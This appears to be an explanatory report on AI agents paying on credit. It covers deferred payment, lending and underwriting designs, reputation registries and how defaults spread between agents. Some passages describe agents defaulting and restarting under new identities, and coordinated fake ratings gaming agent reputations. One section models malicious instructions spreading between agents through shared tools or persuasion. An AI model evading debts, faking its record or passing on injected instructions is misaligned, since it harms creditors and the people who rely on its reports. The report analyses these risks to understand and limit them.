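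Under the proposal, a website answers a crawler's request with a price and a link to its terms. The crawler repeats the request with a signed promise to pay. The website checks the signature against a published key, works out which account the key belongs to, and sends the page. It can add up the charges and bill the account later by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. In the pay per crawl trial, crawlers pay one combined charge at the end of each day.

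The signature identifies the customer but doesn't show that the customer has any money. Suppose a crawler makes 20 requests a second at one cent each:

20 × $0.01 × 86,400 seconds = $17,280

A crawler that runs up $0.20 in charges every second owes $17,280 by the end of the day, with no money set aside to cover it. If its card then fails and nobody blocks the crawler for two more days, the debt reaches $51,840. A seller willing to risk only $100 would have to bill this crawler every 500 seconds, or just over eight minutes.

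According to Cloudflare's *Connect Stripe*, crawlers are also responsible for setting and enforcing their own spending limits, so the crawler's owner decides how much it may owe. In CHIPS, by contrast, each bank capped what it would accept from the others, so the party at risk set the limit.

Cloudflare's *Manage payouts* says the company records a charge when a page is delivered but pays publishers monthly, once they reach a minimum amount. At the same rate, 30 days of crawling would come to $518,400, though many publishers would usually share that sum. Neither page promises that Cloudflare will pay publishers if the crawler's owner doesn't.

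| | x402 batch settlement | MPP sessions | Cloudflare's deferred proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What backs the promise | A deposit | A deposit | An account linked to a signature |
| Time to collect after the buyer asks for its money back | 24 hours in the example, at least 15 minutes | 15 minutes | No deposit to collect from |
| What the seller can lose if the buyer doesn't pay | Vouchers it fails to claim in time | Spending it fails to collect in time | Everything delivered since the last paid bill |

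x402's developers chose a deposit for batch settlement. x402's *Writing* page lists Cam Whiteside, who had worked on Cloudflare's proposal, among the authors of the announcement. Cloudflare's newer Monetization Gateway, which will let its customers charge for any online resource, is also due to start with stablecoin payments over x402. In their announcement of it, Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, note that companies have sold computing by the call for years, but only to "a known buyer" with an account. An x402 buyer needs no account, so a seller that let it pay later might not know whom to bill.

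### What a loan to an agent costs

Banks estimate the average cost of a loan's credit risk by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure is the amount owed when the borrower defaults, and loss given default is the share of it that the lender never recovers. Suppose D supplies the $90 of computing and lets C pay later. If 5% of customers like C default and D recovers nothing from them, D's expected loss is 0.05 × 1 × $90 = $4.50. C makes only $5 on the job, so if D raised its price to cover the risk, C would lose nearly all its profit.

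D can lower any of the three numbers. If C puts up $45 as collateral, loss given default falls to 50% and the expected loss to $2.25. If D delivers half the computing and waits for payment before delivering the rest, C can owe at most $45, and the expected loss is again $2.25. Checking C's owner and payment history may reduce the probability of default.

D loses either $90 or nothing on each loan, and $4.50 is the average. Over 100 such loans, it would lose about $450 if the defaults are independent, and much more in a bad month if many of its customers fail at the same time.

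A few companies already offer agents credit. t54 runs ClawCredit, a credit line for x402 purchases. An agent applies by having its code audited. ClawCredit makes the blockchain payment, so t54 bears the credit risk instead of the seller. Clawloan's *Agent Documentation* describes loans to agents of up to seven days, with no collateral or human approval, at 2% to 8% a year.

Clawloan's rates leave little room for defaults. At 8% a year, a $100 loan earns about 15 cents in seven days. If borrowers that default repay nothing, about one default in 650 loans would wipe out the interest. The rates may never have been tested in practice. In February, *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money* (George, 2026), a blog post published under an AI agent's name, reported that Clawloan held $71 and had made no loans. The post is weak evidence, but nothing suggests that much lending had taken place.

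### Who owes an agent's debt

An AI agent has no legal personality, so the person or company that used it to make a contract normally owes the debt. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. If C orders $90 of computing from D on credit, C's owner owes D $90, whether or not B pays C.

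The answer is less certain if the owner never gave the agent permission to borrow. D would have to argue that the owner had authorised the loan or had made it look authorised. D can avoid most of that argument by signing a written agreement with the owner before the agent starts to borrow.

Knowing who owes the money doesn't guarantee payment. If C's owner is a limited company with $50 in the bank, D usually can't pursue the company's shareholders for the rest. A developer could put each agent in a separate company and let the unsuccessful companies fail. Debts this small are rarely worth a lawsuit anyway, so small lenders depend heavily on borrowers having some other reason to repay.

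### Starting again under a new identity

Reputation can be such a reason. Dong (2023), in *Towards anonymous undercollateralized loans*, examines when anonymous borrowers would repay because a default would cost them later credit. A borrower that cares only about money repays a loan of size L if

V − N ≥ L

where V is what its present identity is worth to it in future business, and N is what a new identity would be worth, after the cost of setting it up.

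Suppose C owes $90, and its good record lets it earn $200 from future jobs done on credit. If C could earn only $20 under a new identity, defaulting would cost it $180, so it would repay. But if lenders offered newcomers nearly the same terms, C might earn $190 under a new identity. Defaulting would then cost it $10 and save it $90.

A developer can copy an agent's model, instructions and memory to a new wallet in minutes, and the copy works as well as the original. The lender then loses its security, even though the borrower's abilities haven't changed. People and companies can change their names too, but doing so takes time and leaves traces.

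Lenders can respond by making N small, for example by giving every new identity a tiny limit, but this also penalises honest newcomers, who need credit most because they have no money saved. Lenders can instead attach the record to the owner, who is harder to replace than the agent.

### What agents' public records are worth

ERC-8004 is a public registry on several blockchains, meant to give agents lasting identities and reputations. It opened on Ethereum in January 2026. Agents register a description of themselves, and other users can rate them. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May, a total of 173,473 agents and more than 150,000 ratings.

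| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

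A lender that trusted the average rating would be easy to fool. If it required an average of at least 90, an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could qualify by adding ten ratings of 100, at a cost of about 2.7 cents on Base. The median agent that Xiong and colleagues examined needed only one such rating to reach 90. The contract also doesn't limit ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have pulled its average down to zero.

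The averages often mean little because some reviewers used the rating field for dollar revenue, some for response times and others for yes-or-no answers. The registry's designers warn against averaging unfiltered ratings and expect other services to select trustworthy reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such system had emerged yet.

The estimated share of coordinated reviewers may be too high. Reviewers were flagged if their wallets traced back to the same original source of funds, which could also be true of unrelated customers of one exchange or platform. The lack of evidence for the ratings is harder to dispute. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses.

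Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task. This would help lenders but would not be enough on its own, because owners can make their agents pay each other, as in the fictitious x402 payments that Ling and colleagues traced. An ERC-8004 identity is also a transferable token, so someone planning to default could buy an agent with a genuine record of good behavior.

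### An underwriter with premiums and collateral

A lender that can't trust an agent's record can pay someone else to take the risk. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an underwriter, a firm that accepts risk for a fee, should do this for agents that handle customers' money. Two of the paper's seven authors work at t54, the company behind ClawCredit.

The scheme separates the agent's fee from the money the agent handles, and holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. Before the customer hands over any other money, the underwriter sets a premium for the customer and may require collateral from the agent. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, the customer is reimbursed first from the collateral and then by the underwriter. If the agent refuses to post collateral, the customer can cancel or go ahead without cover.

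The premium follows the expected-loss formula, with a margin on top:

premium = p × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ)

Here p is the estimated chance of failure, M is the amount the customer hands over, c is the share of M that the collateral covers, and λ is the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. Suppose B gives C $95 to buy data, p is 10%, the collateral covers half, and the margin is 20%. The premium is 0.10 × 0.5 × $95 × 1.2 = $5.70, which is more than B's $5 profit. With 80% collateral, the premium would be $2.28, but C would have to lock up $76.

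Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which agents failed 15% of the time on average. Customers bought cover only if they thought it was worth the price, and agents became less willing to post collateral as the underwriter asked for more. With perfect risk estimates, the margin had these effects:

| Underwriter's margin | Jobs for which customers chose cover | Fall in customers' average loss | Underwriter's final balance |
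|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.6% | 61% | −$1,412 |
| 100% | 12.6% | 24% | Positive |

The underwriter did best at a margin of 60%, finishing with $9,431. Collateral also prevented some failures, because agents that refused to post it often lost the job. The share of failures fell by between 12% and 23%, whatever the margin.

The fall in customers' losses leaves out the premiums they paid, so it overstates how much they gained. The underwriter's −$1,412 reflects chance in one simulated run, because with perfect estimates and no margin, premiums equal expected payouts and expected profit is zero. It therefore doesn't prove, as Hua and colleagues claim, that an underwriter can't survive on a fair premium, but it does illustrate why an underwriter needs reserves.

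Poor estimates did far more harm. When the underwriter missed every risky job, it charged too little, customers rushed to buy cover, and it ended with a balance of −$67,483. The cover removed up to 91% of customers' losses in that case, but only because the simulation let the underwriter keep paying long after its money had run out.

Hua and colleagues assumed the failure rate and the behaviour of customers and agents, and say they didn't try to match real markets. They also assumed that jobs fail independently of one another. They see measuring how often agents fail as the main difficulty, and the underwriter would have to do this using the same unreliable records that made an underwriter necessary.

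### Sponsors who lose credit

*Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (Estevez, 2026) describes a lending design in which someone must vouch for each newcomer, so it doesn't rely on public ratings. Estevez works at Divine Research, which makes unsecured stablecoin loans. The design is for borrowers known only by pseudonyms, so it could apply to agents as well as people.

A few trusted "seed" accounts start with all the borrowing capacity. They can pass some of it to accounts they sponsor, which can do the same. An account earns extra capacity by repaying loans. A sponsor can't create capacity by opening more accounts, because $100 split among a hundred accounts is still $100 in total.

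Suppose a seed with $1,000 of capacity sponsors P, and P sponsors C. C borrows $90 and never repays it:

| | Before the default | After the default |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity C has earned | $10 | $0 |
| Capacity P has passed to C | $100 | $20 |
| Capacity P has earned | $30 | $0 |
| Capacity the seed has passed to P | $300 | $250 |
| The seed's own capacity | $1,000 | $950 |

The system's total capacity falls by the unpaid $90, from $1,040 to $950. P can still borrow $230, but it can't take back the $80 of capacity that C has used up. This gives P a reason to choose carefully whom it sponsors. Sponsors also earn interest on the capacity that backs a loan.

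None of this repays the lender. P and the seed lose credit limits, not dollars, and the lender is still short of $90 in cash. It has to recover that through interest from the borrowers who do repay. Estevez shows that the lender breaks even when the interest on a loan is at least

loan × D ÷ (1 − D)

where D is the probability of default. For a $90 loan with a 5% default risk, that comes to $4.74. It is slightly more than the $4.50 expected loss, because borrowers who default don't pay the interest either.

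Another rule deals with borrowers who repay small loans only to qualify for a larger one and then disappear. Each repayment can raise a borrower's capacity by no more than the interest just paid to the lender. Someone who pays $4.74 in interest gains at most $4.74 of extra credit, so the extra money they could steal never exceeds what they have already paid. But honest borrowers also gain capacity slowly. C would have to repay 19 loans of $90 to earn another $90 of capacity.

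The proofs show that the accounting is consistent, but Estevez does not test it on real loans. The proofs assume that the seeds are creditworthy and that someone can estimate D. They do not cover sponsors who collude or shocks that hit many borrowers at once.

### What unsecured lending has cost so far

No lender appears to have published a default rate for loans to AI agents. The closest available figures come from Divine Research's loans to people. Oramas (2025) reported in *Divine Research Issues 30,000 Unbacked Crypto Loans Using Sam Altman’s World ID* that the company had made more than 30,000 short-term USDC loans since December 2024. It used iris scans to check borrowers' identities and charged 20% to 30% interest. About 40% of first loans defaulted.

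At that default rate, Estevez's formula gives a break-even charge of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 67% of the loan. Even if borrowers paid the full 20% to 30% on each short loan, the charge would cover a default rate of only 17% to 23%. Divine therefore needed to make up its losses elsewhere. Oramas reports that Divine counted on interest and on reclaiming free tokens.

Divine treats early defaults as part of its screening. According to Blockworks' *Divine raises $6.6M to expand Credit lending protocol*, borrowing limits start small and rise to up to $1,000 for people who repay on time, which encourages dishonest borrowers to default while they owe little. By the time of that report, Divine had made more than 175,000 loans to over 100,000 borrowers.

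A lender to agents could also start with small limits, but Divine's limits work partly because it identifies borrowers by iris scan, so one person can't easily borrow under several identities. If a developer can register 1,000 agents and each qualifies for a $10 first loan, the lender has $10,000 at risk with one borrower.

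## Can one agent's default spread to others?

A lender that loses $10,000 to one developer's agents may be unable to pay its own suppliers, who may then miss payments of their own. Economists call this contagion. American regulators worried about it in the 1980s, when a simulation suggested that a single failure on the CHIPS payment network could cause more than a third of the other banks to fail.

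There is no known case of one AI agent's default causing another agent to default. Defaults have had few chances to spread, because most agent payments are tiny and settle at once or draw on a deposit, and few agents seem to owe one another money. A small cascade could also go unnoticed, because a blockchain records the payments that agents make but not the ones they miss. The evidence on how defaults spread therefore comes from banks, mathematical models and simulations. Even *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), which catalogues the harm that AI agents might do together, relies on published examples and two scenarios of its own, about an electricity grid and a welfare system.

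### How much each debtor can pay

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, set out the standard method for tracing defaults through a group of firms that owe one another money. Each debtor pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, and what it has includes whatever the others pay it. If it can't pay everyone in full, it hands over everything, and its creditors share the money in proportion to what they are owed. As an equation:

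p_j = min(o_j, e_j + Σ_i s_ij × p_i)

Here p_j is the total debtor j pays, o_j is what it owes, e_j is its own cash, and s_ij is the share of debtor i's payments that goes to j.

When debts form a chain, the first debtor's payment determines how much the second can pay, and so on. If the debts form a loop, every payment depends on all the others. The usual solution is to assume that everyone pays in full, calculate what each debtor could then pay, and repeat with the new figures until they stop changing.

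Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists, and that only one exists under certain conditions. Stachurski's *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022) showed that those conditions are needed only if a group of debtors has no cash of its own and receives none from outside. Suppose two agents owe each other $100 and neither has any money. The equation holds if both pay the same amount, anywhere from nothing to $100. On a blockchain, neither could make the first payment, but netting would cancel both debts without any cash.

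### The chain on credit

Suppose B, C and D have delivered their work on credit and payment is now due. A owes B $100 but has only $40. B and C each have $5 of their own.

| Debtor | Own money | Receives | Owes | Pays | Leaves unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | $0 | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| B | $5 | $40 | $95 | $45 | $50 |
| C | $5 | $45 | $90 | $50 | $40 |

A's default causes B to default, which causes C to default. D gets $50 of the $90 it is owed, although it never dealt with A. The unpaid debts add up to $150, but the actual loss is the $60 that A couldn't pay. B and C each lose their $5 of savings and the $5 they expected to earn, and D loses the other $40.

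These figures may be too optimistic because they assume B hands over every dollar it has. An agent that can start again under a new identity might keep the $45. C would then have only its own $5 to pay D, and D would lose $85.

The model also assumes that creditors share a defaulting agent's money in proportion to what they are owed, which is a bankruptcy rule that wallets don't follow. If an agent with $50 owes five sellers $20 each, the model gives each seller $10. On a blockchain, the first two sellers would be paid in full and the other three would get nothing. If each seller can survive losing $10 but not $20, the model predicts no further defaults, while the blockchain payments would lead to three.

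*Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017), a review of this research, notes that the model also leaves out debts that rank ahead of others and debts that fall due at different times. Timing can cause a default even when everyone has enough money. If C must pay D on Monday but B doesn't have to pay C until Friday, C will miss its payment unless it can borrow for four days.

### Larger buffers and money set aside

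Each agent in the middle absorbs part of the loss before passing on the rest. If B and C had more money of their own, D would lose less:

| Own money held by B and by C | B pays C | C pays D | D's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 each | $40 | $40 | $50 |
| $5 each | $45 | $50 | $40 |
| $15 each | $55 | $70 | $20 |
| $25 each | $65 | $90 | $0 |
| $55 each | $95 | $90 | $0 |

If B and C each hold a $25 buffer, D gets its full $90, but B still defaults and C has nothing left. B would need to keep $55 idle to pay C in full, which is a lot for a job that earns it $5. C would then need no buffer against A's default.

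Pre-funding would reveal the problem earlier. If A had to put $100 in escrow before B started, A would fail to fund it and B would refuse the job. A's owner would get no report, but nobody would lose any money.

An escrow for A's payment alone doesn't protect C and D if B fails to deliver. Suppose D supplies the computing and C the data, both on credit, and B never finishes the report. The $100 goes back to A. B has only $5 of its own to pay C, so C can pay D only $10. D loses $80, twice as much as it lost when A ran short. With all three payments in escrow, C and D would be paid and B would lose its own $95.

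Even a fully pre-funded chain can stall. Suppose D accepts the job and never supplies the computing. C can't collect the data, so B can't write the report. Every buyer gets its money back from escrow, but only when the escrows expire. If B has put all of its $950 into ten jobs that depend on D, and the escrows last seven days, it can't take other work for a week. At its usual profit of $50 every three days, the delay costs B about $117. B may also miss other bills that week, so D's failure can still spread through a shortage of cash.

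### When connections absorb losses

*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) models four regions whose banks keep deposits with one another. If customers in one region withdraw more than usual, its banks can draw on their deposits in the other regions.

This works only while the regions together have enough cash, because the deposits move cash between regions without creating any. If total withdrawals exceed that cash, some banks must sell long-term investments early and at a loss. When every region has deposits in all the others, each can bear a small part of the loss, and the crisis may spread no further. If each region is connected only to a neighbour, that neighbour takes most of the loss and may fail and pass losses on. Banks further away have no reason to sell anything until the crisis reaches them.

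But more connections don't always help. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) compares networks in which every bank owes and is owed the same total. For small losses, the safest network is one in which each bank spreads its debts evenly across all the others, and the most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to one other bank. A 2013 summary of the research, published under the same title by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, compares the ring to a credit chain, like the one formed by A, B, C and D.

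Once losses pass a certain size, the heavily connected network becomes one of the most fragile. The healthy banks no longer have enough spare money to cover the loss, so it spreads through the connections and they fail too. A network split into groups of banks that owe little to other groups then does better, because outside creditors bear more of the loss and the other groups survive.

A simplified example shows the change. Suppose one agent fails, and twelve others can each lose $10 before they fail too:

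| Unpaid debt of the failed agent | It owes all twelve equally | It owes only two, which owe nothing to the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Each loses $5 and none fails | Each of the two loses $30 and both fail |
| $180 | Each loses $15 and all twelve fail | Each of the two loses $90 and both fail |

In the right-hand column, whatever the two agents can't absorb falls on their own suppliers outside the group.

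The number of connections is also a poor guide to which failure would do the most damage. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a measure called harmonic distance, which depends on how closely debts link a bank to every other bank. They show that common measures of a bank's importance can fail to identify the most dangerous bank.

In the star-shaped networks that Ling and colleagues mapped, the hub loses only a small sale when one payer fails, but its own failure can affect every payer that has a deposit with it or depends on its service.

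### Failures with a common cause

Agents can also fail together without owing one another anything, because many of them depend on the same things:

| What the agents share | What could go wrong | Who is exposed first |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model | A faulty update makes many agents overspend or stop paying | Their owners and any sellers that gave them credit |
| A stablecoin | Its price falls below a dollar, as USDC's did in March 2023 | Holders that owe ordinary dollars |
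| A facilitator | It goes offline or wrongly reports that payments have settled | Sellers that rely on it |
| A blockchain | It stops adding blocks or drops recent payments | Agents waiting for money and sellers that delivered early |

Base stopped adding blocks for about half an hour in August 2025. Even cautious sellers may depend on the same facilitator, since one settlement system served most of the active x402 sellers that Ling and colleagues found on Base.

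A shared cause also makes lending riskier without changing the average loss. Suppose D again makes 100 loans of $90, each with a 5% chance of default, so its average total loss is $450. If the borrowers default independently, D has only about a 1% chance of losing more than $900. If they all run on the same model and default together, the average is still $450, but D has a 5% chance of losing the full $9,000.

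Lending to more borrowers doesn't remove this danger. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove this for large groups of agents that share a model. Both work in the Federal Reserve system, but the paper, dated 22 August, is preliminary and gives only their own views. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

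M × p ÷ (1 − τ) + μ

Here p is the chance of a shared failure, M is the extra loss per agent when it happens, and μ is the average loss from individual failures. If τ is 95%, the formula gives the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. It applies when p is no larger than 1 − τ.

Suppose 4% of D's borrowers default for their own reasons, which costs $3.60 a loan on average. There is also a 1% chance that a shared fault makes every borrower default, which adds the other $86.40. The average loss is then $4.46 a loan, but in the worst 5% of cases it averages

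$86.40 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05 + $3.60 = $20.88

A lender with enough loans could bring this figure down almost to $3.60 if there were no shared fault, but with the fault it stays close to $20.88 however many loans D makes.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that developers and regulators have to limit dependence on any one AI model in advance, because monitoring can't undo an irreversible loss. But they assume how a shared fault behaves, and their numbers are illustrative. They describe fitting their own model to real agents as an unsolved problem.

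### A threshold for contagion

Nagaraj and Lee also model how a compromise, such as a malicious instruction, spreads between agents that share tools or login details. The outcome depends on the branching ratio:

β = c × q

Here c is the average number of agents connected to each agent, and q is the chance that the compromise passes along a connection. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. If β is above 1, it may reach a large share of them, S, which satisfies

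S = 1 − e^(−βS)

Suppose each agent is connected to ten others. If q is 8%, β is 0.8, and an outbreak of defaults reaches about five agents on average, even in a network of a million. If q is 15%, β is 1.5, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches 58% of the network.

Splitting the agents into five isolated groups of equal size would limit an outbreak from a single starting point to about 12% of the total. It wouldn't help against an attacker who could start an outbreak in every group.

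Agents can also pass on bad instructions by persuading one another, without any technical fault. Under certain conditions, the branching ratios for shared tools and persuasion can be added together. Ratios of 0.7 for shared tools and 0.5 for persuasion would each be safe alone, but their sum of 1.2 is above the safe threshold of 1.

Unpaid debts spread differently. In the chain from A to D, each debtor has only one creditor, so each default can cause at most one more, and every buffer reduces the loss passed to the next agent. Defaults would pass the threshold only if each one caused more than one other on average. For example, if each failing agent owed money to four others and had a 30% chance of bringing down each of them, it would cause an average of 1.2 further defaults. Nobody publishes enough data on what agents owe to estimate the actual average.

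### Payments that all happen at once

Davidovic and Tourpe worry about the timing of payments as well as losses. If many agents use similar models and pursue the same goals, they may all try to pay at once. Payment systems would then need more cash during the day and could become congested. Users would see payments fail, payment companies would face delays, and central banks might have to supply emergency cash.

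A company whose 200 agents each have a $50 limit but share a balance of $2,000 could face the same problem. If a price alert prompts all 200 to spend $50 in the same second, 160 payments fail, even though every agent has stayed within its limit.

Davidovic and Tourpe base this concern on research on trading programs and on payments between banks. They report no case of agents' payments causing such congestion.

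Agents might also move together because they watch one another. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with a number, λ, which measures how strongly each agent follows the average behaviour of the others. Following multiplies the average harm by

1 ÷ (1 − λ)

The multiplier is 1.25 if λ is 0.2 in calm conditions, and 5 if λ rises to 0.8 under stress. The harm then quadruples even if every agent uses a different AI model and none has become more likely to make a mistake. New York's banks behaved in a similar way after Herstatt failed. In the mathematical model, dividing agents into groups that don't respond to one another reduces the danger, provided that stress hits each group independently.

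### A simulated lending market

Li (2026), in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, tested whether a shared influence as small as the order of options in a menu could by itself change how much AI agents borrowed.

Each simulated market had 15 borrowers. Five ran on Llama 3.1 8B, five on Qwen 2.5 7B and five on Mistral 7B, all small models that anyone can download. Each borrower started with some debt, some cash and between 5 and 15 invented tokens as collateral. In each of 15 rounds, it could borrow USDC to buy more tokens, sell tokens to repay debt, or do nothing. It couldn't borrow more if that would bring its debt above 70% of the value of its tokens. If the debt rose above 80%, the market sold some of the tokens to repay it.

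Li ran 12 matched pairs of markets. In one market of each pair, all 15 borrowers saw the three actions in the same order. In the other, different borrowers saw different orders. The order contained no useful information, but it had a large effect in the markets where everyone saw the same one:

| Average per market, except where stated | Borrowing listed first | Repayment listed first |
|---|---|---|
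| Rise in debt | $5,559 | $1,792 |
| Debt at the end | $11,435 | $7,218 |
| Borrowers in all four markets owing over 70% of their tokens' original price | 16 | 2 |
| Calculated loss if the token's price then fell 30% | $630 | $151 |

Only two of the 8,100 possible ways to assign the orders would have given a result at least as extreme as the one observed on Li's main test, which also took the matched markets into account. Sharing a menu made the results about twice as varied from one market to the next, but it didn't raise debt on average, because the effect could go either way.

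The markets that listed borrowing first ended with 58% more debt but about four times the calculated losses. After a 30% fall, $100 of tokens would be worth $70. Whoever repaid the debt in exchange for the tokens would also receive an 8% bonus, so the lender could recover at most $64.81. The lender would therefore lose nothing on a $60 loan but $5.19 on a $70 loan. Losses rose more than debt because the extra borrowing pushed more agents' loans above $64.81 per $100 of tokens.

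The 70% limit only partly offset the menu's effect. Li replayed the agents' requests with and without the market's rules and found that 41% of the difference in borrowing remained under the rules, compared with 93% of the difference in repayment. The rules could block a new loan but could not force anyone to sell tokens to pay down an existing one.

Using three models also gave less variety than it seemed to, because Llama bought 86% of the tokens purchased on credit and made all the sales, while Qwen never traded. The number of models in a market can therefore overstate how many independent decisions agents are making.

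No borrower defaulted in any of the markets, so the losses in the table are calculated. The borrowers owed money to a lending pool rather than to one another, so one borrower's default couldn't leave another unpaid. Borrowers could still affect one another through the token's price. When Li allowed forced sales to lower that price and trigger further sales, the average calculated loss in markets with a shared menu rose from $323 to $586.

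The market was much simpler than a real one, with no interest and only one kind of collateral. Two larger models, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Gemini 4 Argon, never traded in tests without news. In a market with news, the menu changed how much a group of larger models borrowed, but the effect was about a quarter as large as for the small models.

### Which backstops could work

Banks and clearing houses use several methods to stop one failure from causing others. Agents have little access to most of them so far:

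| Backstop | Who could provide it | Does it exist between agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure caps | Sellers and lenders | Yes, for individual sellers and lenders, but not for everything an agent owes |
| Central counterparty | A clearing house, card network or bank | None known |
| Default fund | Members of a clearing house or payment network | None known |
| Lender of last resort | A central bank, through the owner's bank | No direct access |

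An exposure cap limits how much one debtor can owe at a time. Suppose everyone in the chain delivers a fifth of the work and waits for payment before starting the next fifth. A then never owes B more than $20. A has $40, so it pays for the first two parts and defaults on the third. B has $7 by then, its original $5 and $2 of profit, so it pays C $7 of the $19 it owes. C adds $7 of its own and pays D $14 of the $18 it owes. D loses $4, compared with $40 when all the work was on credit.

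Any seller can introduce such a cap on its own, as long as it can divide the work into parts. Sessions in the Machine Payments Protocol already let a seller stop after one unpaid chunk. But a seller that limits A to $20 can't see whether A owes $20 to each of fifty other sellers. To cap A's total debt, someone would have to collect information from all the sellers and know which wallets belong to the same owner.

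A central counterparty is a clearing house that takes over both sides of each debt. After netting, A would owe its $100 to the clearing house, which would owe B and C $5 each and D $90. If A could pay only $40, the clearing house would still pay the other three in full and would have to cover the remaining $60 itself.

The clearing house would normally use A's collateral first, then some of its own capital and a default fund that all members pay into. If A had posted no collateral and a hundred members had each put $5 into the fund, they could cover the $60 for 60 cents each. Members of real clearing houses sometimes have to pay. When a single Norwegian power trader defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in September 2018, the members' default fund covered about €107 million of the loss.

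Shared failures are much harder to cover. If twenty agents on the same model each defaulted on $60, the shortfall would be $1,200. The fund holds $500, so the clearing house would need another $700 and might itself fail. The 2012 principles require central counterparties to prepare for the default of their largest member, or the two largest in some cases. Those preparations would offer little protection if one faulty update affected hundreds of members.

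A clearing house also needs to know that a debt is due. It could guarantee payment for a data query whose result a program can check, but it would struggle with a market report that A's owner considers too poor to pay for. The closest existing service to a clearing house is Mastercard's guarantee to suppliers in Agent Pay for Machines, though it covers only payments through one company's network. Sponsor-backed lending can't replace such a guarantee, because it gives the lender no cash after a default.

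A lender of last resort helps firms that have enough assets to repay a loan but are short of cash, as the Bank of New York was in 1985. If A has $100 but can't send it until Monday, a weekend loan would let B pay C on time. If A has only $40, B would need to borrow $50 to pay C in full and couldn't repay it, so the loan would only move the loss to the lender.

Central banks can create new money in a crisis, while a stablecoin issuer needs reserves behind every token. But central banks lend mainly to banks and don't lend to AI agents. So an agent that runs out of cash depends on its owner, and the owner may depend on a bank willing to lend.
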